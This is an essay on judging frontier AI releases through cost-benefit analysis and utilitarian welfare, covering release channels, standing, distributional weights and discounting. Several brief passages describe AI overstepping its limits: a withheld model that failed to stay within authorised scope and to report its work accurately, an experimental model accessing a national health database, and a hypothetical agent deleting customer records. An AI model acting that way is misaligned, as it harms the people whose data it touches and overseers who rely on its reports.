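# Weighing the social harms and benefits of releasing a frontier AI model

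## The release decision and two ways of judging it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. After training one, a company must decide who may use it and on what terms, and governments sometimes take part in the decision. A popular model can save a hundred million people some time each week. It can also make fraud cheaper, so that people who have never used the model lose money or spend longer checking whether messages are real, and it may slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe.

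A developer that considers only its own finances will miss many of the harms and benefits of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, states that AI developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks that general-purpose AI creates. Judging a release by its effect on society therefore requires a way to add up everyone's gains and losses. One way is utilitarianism, an ethical theory that says the right choice is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare. Another is cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to assess regulations by valuing each effect in money and adding the results. The two methods often favor the same choice, but they can disagree when the people who gain are richer or poorer than the people who lose.

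### Release options

A developer can keep a model internal. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised scope, or for how it told users about the work it had done. An internal model can still affect outsiders. The same article mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed Australia's health system database. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes two stages of internal use, a research stage in which models run in sealed-off test environments and an internal deployment stage in which employees use them for practical work. The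 company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026, arguing that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted to help the chosen organisations harden their software against AI-assisted attacks. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that nearly 50 partners took part at first and that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

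In a hosted release, the public uses the model through the developer's servers, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses, cut people off, and put safeguards between the user and the model. For example, when Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it automatically sent prompts on some topics to an older, less capable model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

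An open-weight release goes furthest. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or alter it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set such models apart. More people can get hold of them, users can customise them more, and users can adapt and run them on their own machines, while the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor what people do. Because nobody can revoke the release, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of channel as one of two decisions that matter especially at this stage. (The other is what documentation to publish with the weights.)

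A developer's main chance to limit misuse of open weights thus comes before publication. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model trained without cyber-related data, which the company had removed. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without such measures scored 90.5%. Licence terms are a weaker tool. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that military users adopted Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that prohibited this, and concludes that legal protections give little practical security once the weights are public.

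### Why "release or not" is too coarse

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Whether Anthropic has released the model therefore depends on which capabilities and which users one means, and the answer can change over time. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the earlier Mythos 5 became unavailable for a while, and that the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved it.

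Developers can release a model's weights without making them available to everybody. *Beyond the Binary* suggests verified-access programmes for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefit. Only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, give the general form of the problem. Release settles whether a component of an AI system, such as its weights, is available. Access is a matter of whether people can actually use it, and they divide it along three lines:

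- Resourcing covers hardware and running costs.
- Technical usability covers such things as interfaces, the skill a user needs, and the ability to fine-tune the model (to train it further for a particular purpose).
- Utility covers what a given user can get out of the system, including the languages it handles well.

Their cost figures, from early 2025, show how much availability and access can differ. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was an open-weight model, free to download, but running even a compressed version locally took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at its original precision took about $300,000 of chips. GPT-4 was closed, yet anyone could send it text for $10 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The closed model was therefore much easier to use for a student without a research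 budget, or a petty criminal without technical skills. A well-funded group that wanted to strip out safeguards in private would have preferred Llama. Smaller versions of open-weight models can need far less hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that one small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, ran on a personal computer.

Wider access tends to increase both benefits and harms, since more people can benefit from the model and more might use it to do harm. It also makes it harder for the developer to intervene. A developer or government therefore has to consider together who gets which version, at what cost, with which safeguards, and with what chance of reversing the decision. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* describes the method's aim as assessing all the available alternatives before a decision. An analysis that compares only publishing the weights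 and doing nothing would leave out restricted releases, which might be better than either.

### Welfare and willingness to pay

A utilitarian judges a choice by its consequences for the welfare of those affected, meaning how well or badly their lives go, and gives equal amounts of welfare equal importance whoever receives them. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its modern form in the eighteenth century, understood welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain. Others understand it as the satisfaction of a person's preferences, or as the possession of goods such as health and friendship that make a life better whether or not the person wants them. On any of these accounts, the calculation requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

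*Cost–Benefit Analysis* (Hansson, 2010) defines the method as a collection of techniques for weighing advantages against disadvantages in numbers, usually amounts of money. Analysts value a benefit by estimating willingness to pay, the most that the person affected would give up to have it. They usually value a loss by estimating willingness to accept, the least that the person would take to put up with it.

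Suppose a lawyer on $200,000 a year would pay $300 for an AI model that saves her an afternoon, and a farmer on $1,000 a year would pay $5 for the same model because it identifies a disease in his crop. A cost-benefit analysis counts the lawyer's gain as sixty times the farmer's. A utilitarian may well rank the farmer's gain higher, since $5 is a real sacrifice for him and his harvest matters more to his life than an afternoon does to hers. Hansson points out that methods based on willingness to pay give more influence to affluent people, and notes that analysts can correct for income. They do so with distributional weights, multipliers that make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* objects more bluntly that nothing entitles us to suppose that a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another.

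One traditional justification for adding up dollars is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins had persuaded many economists that they had no scientific basis for comparing one person's welfare with another's. Kaldor replied in 1939 that they did not need one. Under his test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, he thought that whether anyone should actually pay the compensation was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

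Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when it leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Everyone affected would have reason to vote for such a change. The dictionary entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the test requires only a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that compensation could leave nobody worse off, but nobody has to pay it. In The Regulatory Review's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Social Welfare Functions*, Duke law professor Matthew Adler gives what he considers the deepest objection. If a policy leaves nobody worse off, we can check that directly and do not need cost-benefit analysis, and if it does leave losers, payments that will never take place do nothing to justify it.

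That seems to me a hard objection to answer on the test's own terms, and Adler does not try to.

He defends cost-benefit analysis in a different way, as a rough substitute for calculating welfare directly. If income and the other things that determine welfare are spread similarly among winners and losers, a sum of dollars is a reasonable proxy for a utilitarian sum. If they are not, the analyst can adjust the dollars or calculate welfare separately. On this defence, the dollar total is only as reliable as the assumption that a dollar matters about equally to the people on each side.

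Both methods let a gain to one person make up for a loss to another, which Hansson calls interpersonal compensability. Some critics reject this whatever units the gains and losses are measured in.

### The value of a statistical life and expected value

Releasing a model could lead to deaths, and a cost-benefit analysis needs a dollar value for them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) defines the value of a statistical life as the cost that individuals will bear to reduce risks that could lead to death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

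Official figures are of the same order of magnitude. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow.

Critics object that it is unethical to put a money value on a life, and some hold that a life has infinite value. The Oxford University Press text points out that if a life has infinite value, it is difficult to explain why saving more people is better than saving fewer. Hansson thinks much of the criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the figure. It is the amount a society does pay, or should pay, to save a life, not a price at which someone may buy the right to kill.

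He is more cautious about using the figure from one setting in another. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a limit on arsenic in drinking water, it used values from studies of the extra pay that male workers receive for dangerous jobs. People may reasonably want to spend more on protection from a risk they cannot avoid than from one they can avoid easily. An analyst who applies a transport department's figure to an AI disaster makes the same kind of transfer, and bystanders to a release can do little to avoid the risk.

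Since a disaster may never happen, its cost also has to reflect its probability. The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the expected cost is $1 billion.

### Diffuse, hard to attribute, uncertain

A harm is diffuse when it falls on so many people that each bears little of it. It is hard to attribute when nobody can tell which model or release caused it. It is uncertain when nobody knows whether it will happen or how large it will be. People who discuss AI often treat these properties as one, but a harm can have any of them without the other two.

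Anthropic said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Someone with an innocent question about cell biology may get a weaker answer and lose a few minutes. The loss is small for each person but spread across a great many users. There is no doubt that it occurs or that Anthropic's safeguards cause it.

Suppose a retired man sends $40,000 to a caller who has cloned his daughter's voice. The loss is certain, and one person bears all of it. The only difficulty is attributing the loss to a particular model, because the recording, if he has one, may not help identify which of many voice models the caller used.

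As an example of uncertainty alone, suppose a company lets a hosted AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, manage its customer records. The agent might exceed its instructions and delete the records. The company would then bear the loss, and the developer could tell from its logs which model had acted, but nobody can say before release whether this will happen.

The number of victims does not make a harm diffuse. In a disaster that kills a million people, each of them loses everything.

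Many real worries combine all three properties. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses effects of widespread deployment that nobody can predict by studying one model. If a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw can appear everywhere at once. If AI agents trade with one another in financial markets, a small error can grow into a large one. In the market case, attribution may fail even with perfect records, because the harm came from an interaction between models and no single model could have produced it alone. In other cases, better records would help. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes watermarks in model weights that identify copies even after someone has modified them. Such a watermark could help trace a harm to its source, but it would not help a developer predict the harm.

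### The example release

The numbers below are invented because real figures for this kind of calculation are mostly missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. Later sections keep these numbers fixed and change one assumption at a time.

This report covers the social harms and benefits over one year when a developer releases a frontier model to the public. It compares release with keeping the model internal, and assumes that none of these effects would occur if the model stayed internal.

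| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to users | 100 million people × $300 | +$30 billion |
| Fraud and time spent checking what is genuine | 2 billion people × $10 | −$20 billion |
| Risk of a disaster | 1/10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million | −$1 billion |
| Net gain | | +$9 billion |

The two billion people who lose $10 include the 100 million users. Leaving the disaster aside, each user ends the year $290 better off, and each of the other 1.9 billion people ends it $10 worse off.

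The release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Users would have to pay $19 billion, or $190 each, to compensate every non-user, which would leave each user with $100. Another $10 from each user would match the expected cost of the disaster, leaving $90 for each of the 100 million users, or the $9 billion in the table. The release passes even if no one makes these payments, in which case 19 out of every 20 people affected are worse off. The gap between those who gain and those who bear the harm also appears outside the example. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real-world incidents and found that people who interact with these systems tend not to take on a substantive risk of harm in return for the benefits.

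The $9 billion is an average over possible outcomes, and no actual year would produce it. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 there is no disaster and the net gain is $10 billion. In the remaining case the deaths alone cost $10 trillion, for a net loss of $9.99 trillion. The choice of $10 million per life matters much less. With the US Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, the expected cost of the disaster rises to $1.42 billion and the net gain falls to $8.58 billion.

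The table also leaves out any effect that nobody has priced. Hansson warns that cost-benefit analyses tend to omit effects that are hard to quantify, such as social isolation and tension between social strata. Both are plausible effects of a widely used AI model, and an analyst who cannot put a figure on them in practice counts them as zero.

A utilitarian cannot yet say whether the example release is good, because the table lists dollar amounts but not how rich the users are or how poor the people who lose $10 are. If a dollar matters about equally to everyone involved, the release raises total welfare. But if most of the users are well off and many of the people who lose $10 live on a few dollars a day, the $20 billion of losses could outweigh the $30 billion of gains.

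## Who counts, and for how much

Leaving the disaster aside, the example release makes its 100 million users $29 billion better off and 1.9 billion other people $19 billion worse off. To judge whether that is an improvement, an analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to include, and how much each dollar should count depending on who gains or loses it and when.

### Standing

A person has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. The social domain is everyone who has standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, introduced the concept because they thought analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted. Their difficult cases include foreigners, people living in a country illegally, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities. They also pointed out that standing takes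 several forms. A person may take part in the decision or only have their preferences counted. An infant has no opinion about a new hospital, but an analyst can still count the infant's welfare, or an adult the infant did not choose can speak for it.

In *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) say an analyst must decide which jurisdiction to use, which people inside it count, and which of their preferences count. They note that most government agencies offer only permissive or vague guidance.

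The "what" question affects the fraud row of the example. Some of the $20 billion that people lose goes to fraudsters. If fraudsters collect $5 billion, an analyst who counted everybody's gains would add that amount to the benefits. The University of Queensland's textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* advises against this. A car thief would pay something for the chance to steal, but analysts leave out preferences for crime. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looked for answers about standing in the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis itself. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, holds that standing is the same issue as rights. On that view, the $5 billion is excluded because the fraudsters had no right to it.

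A utilitarian cannot exclude the fraudsters so easily, because their enjoyment of the money counts like anyone else's. She would condemn fraud for its other effects, such as the fear it causes and the hours people spend checking messages. The example follows the textbook and gives the fraudsters' gains no weight.

### Customers, the nation or everyone

Suppose the developer's home country has 300 million people, 60 million of whom use the model, and everyone in the country is among the two billion who lose $10. The result then depends on whether the analysis counts only people in that country or people elsewhere too.

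| Social domain | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 100 million × $300 = $30 billion | 100 million × $10 = $1 billion | +$29 billion |
| Home country | 60 million × $300 = $18 billion | 300 million × $10 = $3 billion | +$15 billion |
| Rest of the world | 40 million × $300 = $12 billion | 1.7 billion × $10 = $17 billion | −$5 billion |
| Everyone affected | $30 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |

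A company might count only its customers, or only the effects on its own profits, which the University of Queensland calls the investor perspective. The argument for this is that a company knows what its customers want and competes to supply it, while governments use laws and taxes to deal with harm to everyone else. But this division of labour works only if a government has made the company pay for that harm. In the example, no government has done this, so the company would overlook a loss of $19 billion.

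Governments usually count only the effects on people within their national borders. Dobes suggests in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* that the underlying reason is the view that benefits should count only for the people who pay for a project through their taxes. That reason applies better to a road than to an AI release, because taxpayers do not fund the release, and a foreigner who loses $10 to fraud committed with the model bears that cost just as a citizen would.

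A better argument for the national boundary is that a government gets its powers from its own citizens and answers to them, while other governments can look after their own. The main objection is that withholding help differs from doing harm. A government that spends its health budget at home leaves foreigners no worse off, but one that approves the example release lets 1.66 billion foreigners who never use the model lose $16.6 billion. Someone who thinks citizens have first claim on their government's help may still deny that a border justifies imposing losses on the people beyond it.

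Counting all living people avoids this objection, and utilitarianism requires it. Critics reply that people have special obligations to their families and compatriots, which an impartial sum ignores. Voters can also punish a government that misjudges their interests, but there is no world electorate to do the same to a developer, so one that claims to count everyone mostly relies on its own guesses about people it has never consulted.

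In the example, the home government would approve the release whether it counted only its citizens or everyone worldwide, but whom it counts can still change the conditions of release. Suppose a safeguard would cost each user $60 a year in delays and refused requests, and would halve the $10 loss that everyone bears. Worldwide, the safeguard costs $6 billion and saves $10 billion, so it is worth having. In the home country, it costs $3.6 billion and saves $1.5 billion, so a government that counts only its citizens would reject it. A company that counts only its users would also reject it, because it would cost them $6 billion and save them $0.5 billion.

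### Future people, animals and AI systems

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so some of its effects may fall on people who are not yet born. The argument for counting them is that a person's date of birth is no better reason for ignoring their suffering than their place of birth. The usual objection is that future people cannot state preferences, so analysts have to guess what they will want. The decision to release a model may also affect who comes to exist, which raises separate problems. But analysts can still predict a good deal about what future people will want, presumably including safety from poisoning.

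Bentham argued in 1789 that animals count because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason or speak. Cost-benefit analysis normally includes animals only through what people would pay on their behalf. If an AI model helps farmers keep more hens in the same shed, the analysis counts the benefit of cheaper eggs and subtracts whatever people would pay to prevent the crowding, but it leaves out the hens' own loss. The strongest objection to including that loss is that nobody has a reliable scale for comparing a hen's welfare with a person's, and there are so many animals that the choice of scale would determine the result. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, so a loss worth 15 cents to each would outweigh the $10 billion net gain in the example. Defenders of animals answer that an uncertain scale is a poor reason to value the animals' welfare at zero.

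It is uncertain whether AI systems have any welfare to count. Unlike an infant, who has welfare but cannot state preferences, a language model can state preferences fluently without anyone knowing whether it has welfare.

Philosophers say that a being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. People who would extend moral status to some AI systems usually think that experience depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could in principle have it. Others think experience requires a living body, or something about brains that computers lack. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing will produce such statements whether or not it has feelings. In 2025 Anthropic began research on the welfare of its models and gave some of them the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

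Even a small chance that a model suffers could matter, because popular models are used so heavily. Suppose each of the 100 million users has 1,000 conversations with the model in a year, and there is a 1% chance that the model suffers during them. If the suffering in each conversation were as bad as a $10 loss to a person, the expected harm would be 100 billion × 1% × $10, or $10 billion, which cancels the net gain. Nobody can check the 1% or the $10, and if the conversations were pleasant for the model, the same sum would count as a benefit. The best practical objection to giving AI systems standing is therefore that a developer could justify almost any release by assuming that its model enjoys the work.

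### Circular A-4 and the social cost of carbon

Officials have argued for years over whose harms and benefits to count in climate policy. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, tells agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, it told them to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately.

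The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced it. Citizens and residents remained the focus in many circumstances, but agencies could now include foreigners living abroad in their main analysis in some cases, such as when a global count might lead other countries to regulate the same harm or when legal obligations supported it. An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count costs to them too. In the example release, this rule would stop a government from adding the $12 billion that foreign users gain to its national total while leaving out the $17 billion that foreigners lose.

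Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) supported counting cross-border effects on global problems, arguing that this gives a fuller account of the national interest. This reason for counting effects abroad does not depend on valuing foreigners for their own sake.

The social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the long-term damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year, shows how much can depend on whose harm is counted. The gas spreads evenly through the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Ohio does damage all over the world. A working group of US agencies counted all of that damage until 2017, when the first Trump administration disbanded the group and agencies began to count only damage to the United States.

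*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, compares federal estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. Counting only harm within the United States, instead of worldwide, lowered the estimate from $50 to $7 for a ton emitted in 2020 and from $82 to $11 for a ton emitted in 2050. Both sets of estimates use the same economic models and the same 3% discount rate (the percentage by which analysts mark down an effect for each year of delay), so the sevenfold drop comes entirely from the change in whose harm is counted.

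The administration also changed the discount rates from 2.5%, 3% and 5% to 3% and 7%, which lowers the estimate regardless of which countries' damage is counted. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth $5.20 today at 3% and about 12 cents at 7%. Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, objected that the 7% rate was inconsistent with the output of the underlying models. It also argued that a domestic figure ignores damage that spills over from other regions and how one country's efforts affect what others do.

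The Biden administration went back to counting global damage, and its figure eventually reached $190 a ton. The increase from the earlier $50, which also counted global damage, came mainly from lower discount rates and newer estimates of the damage.

In January 2025 an executive order, which the Council on Environmental Quality quotes in a later notice, required agencies to report any global effects of a rule separately from its domestic costs and benefits. In February the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the 2023 circular and reinstated the old one. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that guidance in May revoked the $190 figure.

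*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), by the acting regulatory chief Jeffrey Clark, limits agencies to considering domestic effects unless the law requires more. Clark also tells agencies that have to quantify emissions not to put a dollar value on the damage, because the uncertainties are too great. The 2023 circular had directed agencies not to exclude an effect simply because its size was highly uncertain. In practice, Clark's rule removes the $7 of damage to Americans as well as the damage abroad.

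A legal argument can also exclude some people's harms. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency now argues that the law on vehicle emissions covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. On that reading, the law doesn't cover the harm to an American whose house floods because of global warming. A similar reading of an AI law would leave out a citizen who loses money because fraud has become cheaper everywhere.

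Like carbon dioxide, open weights can do harm far from where they were released, and no government can confine the harm to one side of a border. But a developer can block a hosted model country by country, so a government that counts only its own citizens might have good reason to support a hosted release at home and be indifferent to one abroad.

### Distributional weights

The 2023 circular points out that an analyst who simply adds up dollars is already using distributional weights, all equal to one. The reason to choose different weights is diminishing marginal utility. People spend their first dollars on what they need most, so each further dollar adds less to their welfare.

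A simple model sets welfare equal to the natural logarithm of income. A 1% rise in income then adds the same amount of welfare at any income level, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare for someone on $5,000 a year as for someone on $50,000. Suppose all the users in the example have incomes of $50,000 and everyone else has $5,000.

| Group | Change per person | Number of people | Change in welfare |
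|---|---|---|---|
| Users | ln(50,290 ÷ 50,000) = +0.0058 | 100 million | +0.6 million units |
| Everyone else | ln(4,990 ÷ 5,000) = −0.0020 | 1.9 billion | −3.8 million units |

The release produces a net gain of $10 billion but a net loss of about 3.2 million units of welfare. A smaller income gap could also produce a welfare loss. Users gain $29 billion and the others lose $19 billion, so total welfare falls if a non-user's dollar counts for more than about 1.53 times a user's. With logarithmic welfare and users earning $50,000, that happens when the others earn less than about $33,000.

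The 2023 circular allowed agencies to use a steeper formula:

weight = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−1.4)

The exponent contains the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Logarithmic welfare corresponds to an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 1.4 and a median income of $50,000, the users have a weight of 1 and someone on $5,000 has a weight of about 25. The $19 billion loss then counts as about $477 billion. The circular's formula was written for groups of Americans, and the circular warned that an agency might have to change it for regulations with international scope. Agencies that used weights also had to show the result with every dollar weighted equally.

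The table assumes that poor non-users lose the same $10 as everyone else, and the result depends heavily on this. Someone who earns $5,000 for 2,000 hours of work makes $2.50 an hour, so $10 could represent four hours spent checking suspicious messages. A user who earns $50,000 for the same hours makes $25 an hour, so $10 represents only 24 minutes. If everybody instead loses 24 minutes, each poor non-user loses $1, their total loss falls to about 0.4 million units, and the release raises welfare after all. The release breaks even when each poor non-user loses about $1.50. An analyst with good data on incomes and poor data on who actually loses money could easily get the sign wrong. The circular addressed this problem by instructing agencies not to treat weighted estimates as primary if they were less informative than ordinary ones.

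Weights also do not suit every row of a cost-benefit table. The circular told agencies not to weight the value of a statistical life if they already used the same value for everyone. A poor person would pay less than a rich one to avoid the same risk of death, so a uniform value already corrects for income.

Analysts who want dollars to measure welfare have reason to use weights. Without them, a policy that takes food from people who need it to save time for people who are comfortable can pass the analysis because the winners could have compensated the losers, and so can the next such policy. Germany has used weights for climate damage, along with a discount rate that declines over time. Its social cost of carbon was $218 a ton for 2016, according to Resources, while Canada, which counted global damage at a 3% discount rate, had a central value of $38 for 2020. The weights account for only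 part of that gap.

Donald Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft of the 2023 circular, objected that its treatment of distribution departed from standard practice. He said cost-benefit analysis is meant to determine whether a regulation fixes a market failure and makes the economy more efficient. Other critics worry that combining efficiency and distribution into a single weighted number obscures both, so readers cannot tell whether a policy created wealth or redistributed it.

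Using weights can also justify wasteful ways of helping the poor. With a weight of 25, a safeguard passes the test even if it costs rich users $24 for every $1 it saves a poor non-user. Giving the poor person some of that $24 would be far better. Many economists therefore prefer policies that produce the most dollars and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can move money at a lower cost.

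The argument for leaving distribution to the tax system is strong inside one country with a working welfare state. It is much weaker for the example release, because no tax authority can collect money from a user in California and pay it to a fraud victim in rural Pakistan. If the transfer will not happen, leaving distribution to the tax system means in practice that nobody deals with it.

### Discounting

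To apply a discount rate r, analysts divide an effect that occurs t years from now by (1 + r)^t. The example release covers only one year, so discounting barely affects it. But suppose the release also created a problem that would cost $100 billion to deal with in a hundred years. At a 2% rate, that cost is worth $13.8 billion today, more than the $10 billion net gain. At 3%, it is worth $5.2 billion, so the release's benefits still exceed its costs.

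Economists often break the rate down with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who studied in the 1920s how much a society should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, for which the 2023 circular used 1.4. The remaining term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself just because it comes later.

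The growth term in the discount rate is a distributional weight between generations. Suppose consumption grows by 1.5% a year, so that people a century from now are about 4.4 times as rich as we are. With an elasticity of 1.4, an extra dollar will add about an eighth as much to their welfare as it adds to ours. Discounting their dollars by 2.1% a year (1.4 × 1.5%) gives the same answer. Someone who discounts because our descendants will be richer, but rejects weights between rich and poor people today, has to explain why differences in wealth matter only between generations.

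The formula also shows when ordinary discounting goes wrong. If a release damages the world so badly that people become 1% poorer each year, g is −1%. With no pure time preference, the discount rate becomes −1.4%, so a dollar lost in the future counts for more than a dollar lost now. An analyst who uses a fixed 2% for that outcome assumes that the victims will be richer than we are.

The Office of Management and Budget based its 2% rate on the average return on US government bonds over thirty years, after inflation, rather than on Ramsey's formula. The American Economic Association notes that the 2023 circular let the rate fall gradually for effects further in the future, to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The rate falls because future rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A dollar 200 years from now is worth 13.7 cents today at 1% and 0.3 cents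 at 3%, for an average of about 7 cents. A single rate of 1.3% gives that average, while a rate of 2% would give only about 2 cents. As the delay grows, the lower rate accounts for more of the average, so the equivalent single rate moves closer to it.

People argue most about δ, the rate of pure time preference. Ramsey himself thought it indefensible to count later enjoyment for less merely because it is later. At a rate of 1%, one death today counts for as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now. It is hard to think of anything about the year 2526 that would justify this, and people living then could make the same argument about us.

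The circular defends time preference on the grounds that people may rationally prefer consumption now to consumption later. This has little bearing on a choice that benefits one person and harms someone born later, though it may be a good reason to let someone spend her own savings early.

A better defence of discounting future welfare is that humanity may die out before it exists. If there is a 0.1% chance of that each year, welfare a year from now is 0.1% less likely to exist, and a utilitarian should discount it at about that rate. This is an adjustment for probability, and it supports a rate much lower than 1%. If a release could itself cause extinction, the rate would depend partly on the decision to release.

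Another defence is that setting δ to zero could demand too much of the present generation. The future could be very long, and a small investment now might benefit every later generation. If their welfare counts fully, people today might have to give up most of their income for them. The growth term reduces this burden because later generations will probably be richer, but it does not always remove it. An alternative is to limit what morality can demand of the living without treating future suffering as less bad. This alternative seems preferable for an AI release, since holding back a model for a few months asks much less of people than giving up most of their income.

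### The domains that developers and governments name

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in April 2026 says the company aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". It also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports that state whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. This is a broad scope for a private company to adopt, and it leaves open whether "the world" includes future people, animals or the models themselves, and whether a dollar counts for more in a poor country. The policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on societal effects. A loss of $10 to each of two billion people could therefore count as a cost to the world but not be covered by Anthropic's main procedure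 for weighing harm.

People who argue from rivalry with China consider the interests of a narrower group. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that if US AI companies agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, they should be exempt from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on security. The models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. The think tank notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It wants the rest of the world to build on American technology.

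Some of the Manhattan Institute's reasons would hold even if harms and benefits were counted worldwide. It cites US government tests in which agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on American models. A hijacked agent is as bad for a clinic in Nairobi as for one in Ohio. Other reasons depend on whose benefits are counted. A start-up in Nairobi gains as much from a good free model made in China as from an equally good one made in the US. The institute itself says Chinese models win mainly on price, because many companies compete to host them. A worldwide count would treat those low prices as a benefit.

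A government can even give people in a rival country a negative weight. Suppose 10 million of the foreign users in the example live in such a country. Their $2.9 billion gain is a benefit in a worldwide count and is left out of a national count. A government that cares about its lead over the rival might subtract it. A utilitarian could agree only if she expected the rival's gain to make people worse off overall, counting those in the rival country, for instance by making a war more likely.

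China's leaders have made national calculations of their own. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. The Wire China (2026) observes that the emphasis on open weights has so far suited both the Chinese government and the country's AI industry. The Chinese government can therefore count a release like Kimi K3 as a gain while the US government counts it as a loss. Adding the two national results would not give the total for the world, because neither includes the effects on people in other countries, such as the start-up in Nairobi.

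## Total and average welfare

An analyst who has decided whose welfare to count can still rank outcomes in two ways. On the total view, the better outcome has the larger sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. On the average view, it has more welfare per person. If the same people exist whichever option the developer chooses, the two rankings are identical, because the average is the total divided by a fixed number. If we treat dollars as welfare for now, the example release adds $9 billion in total, or a little over $1 for each of the world's eight billion people.

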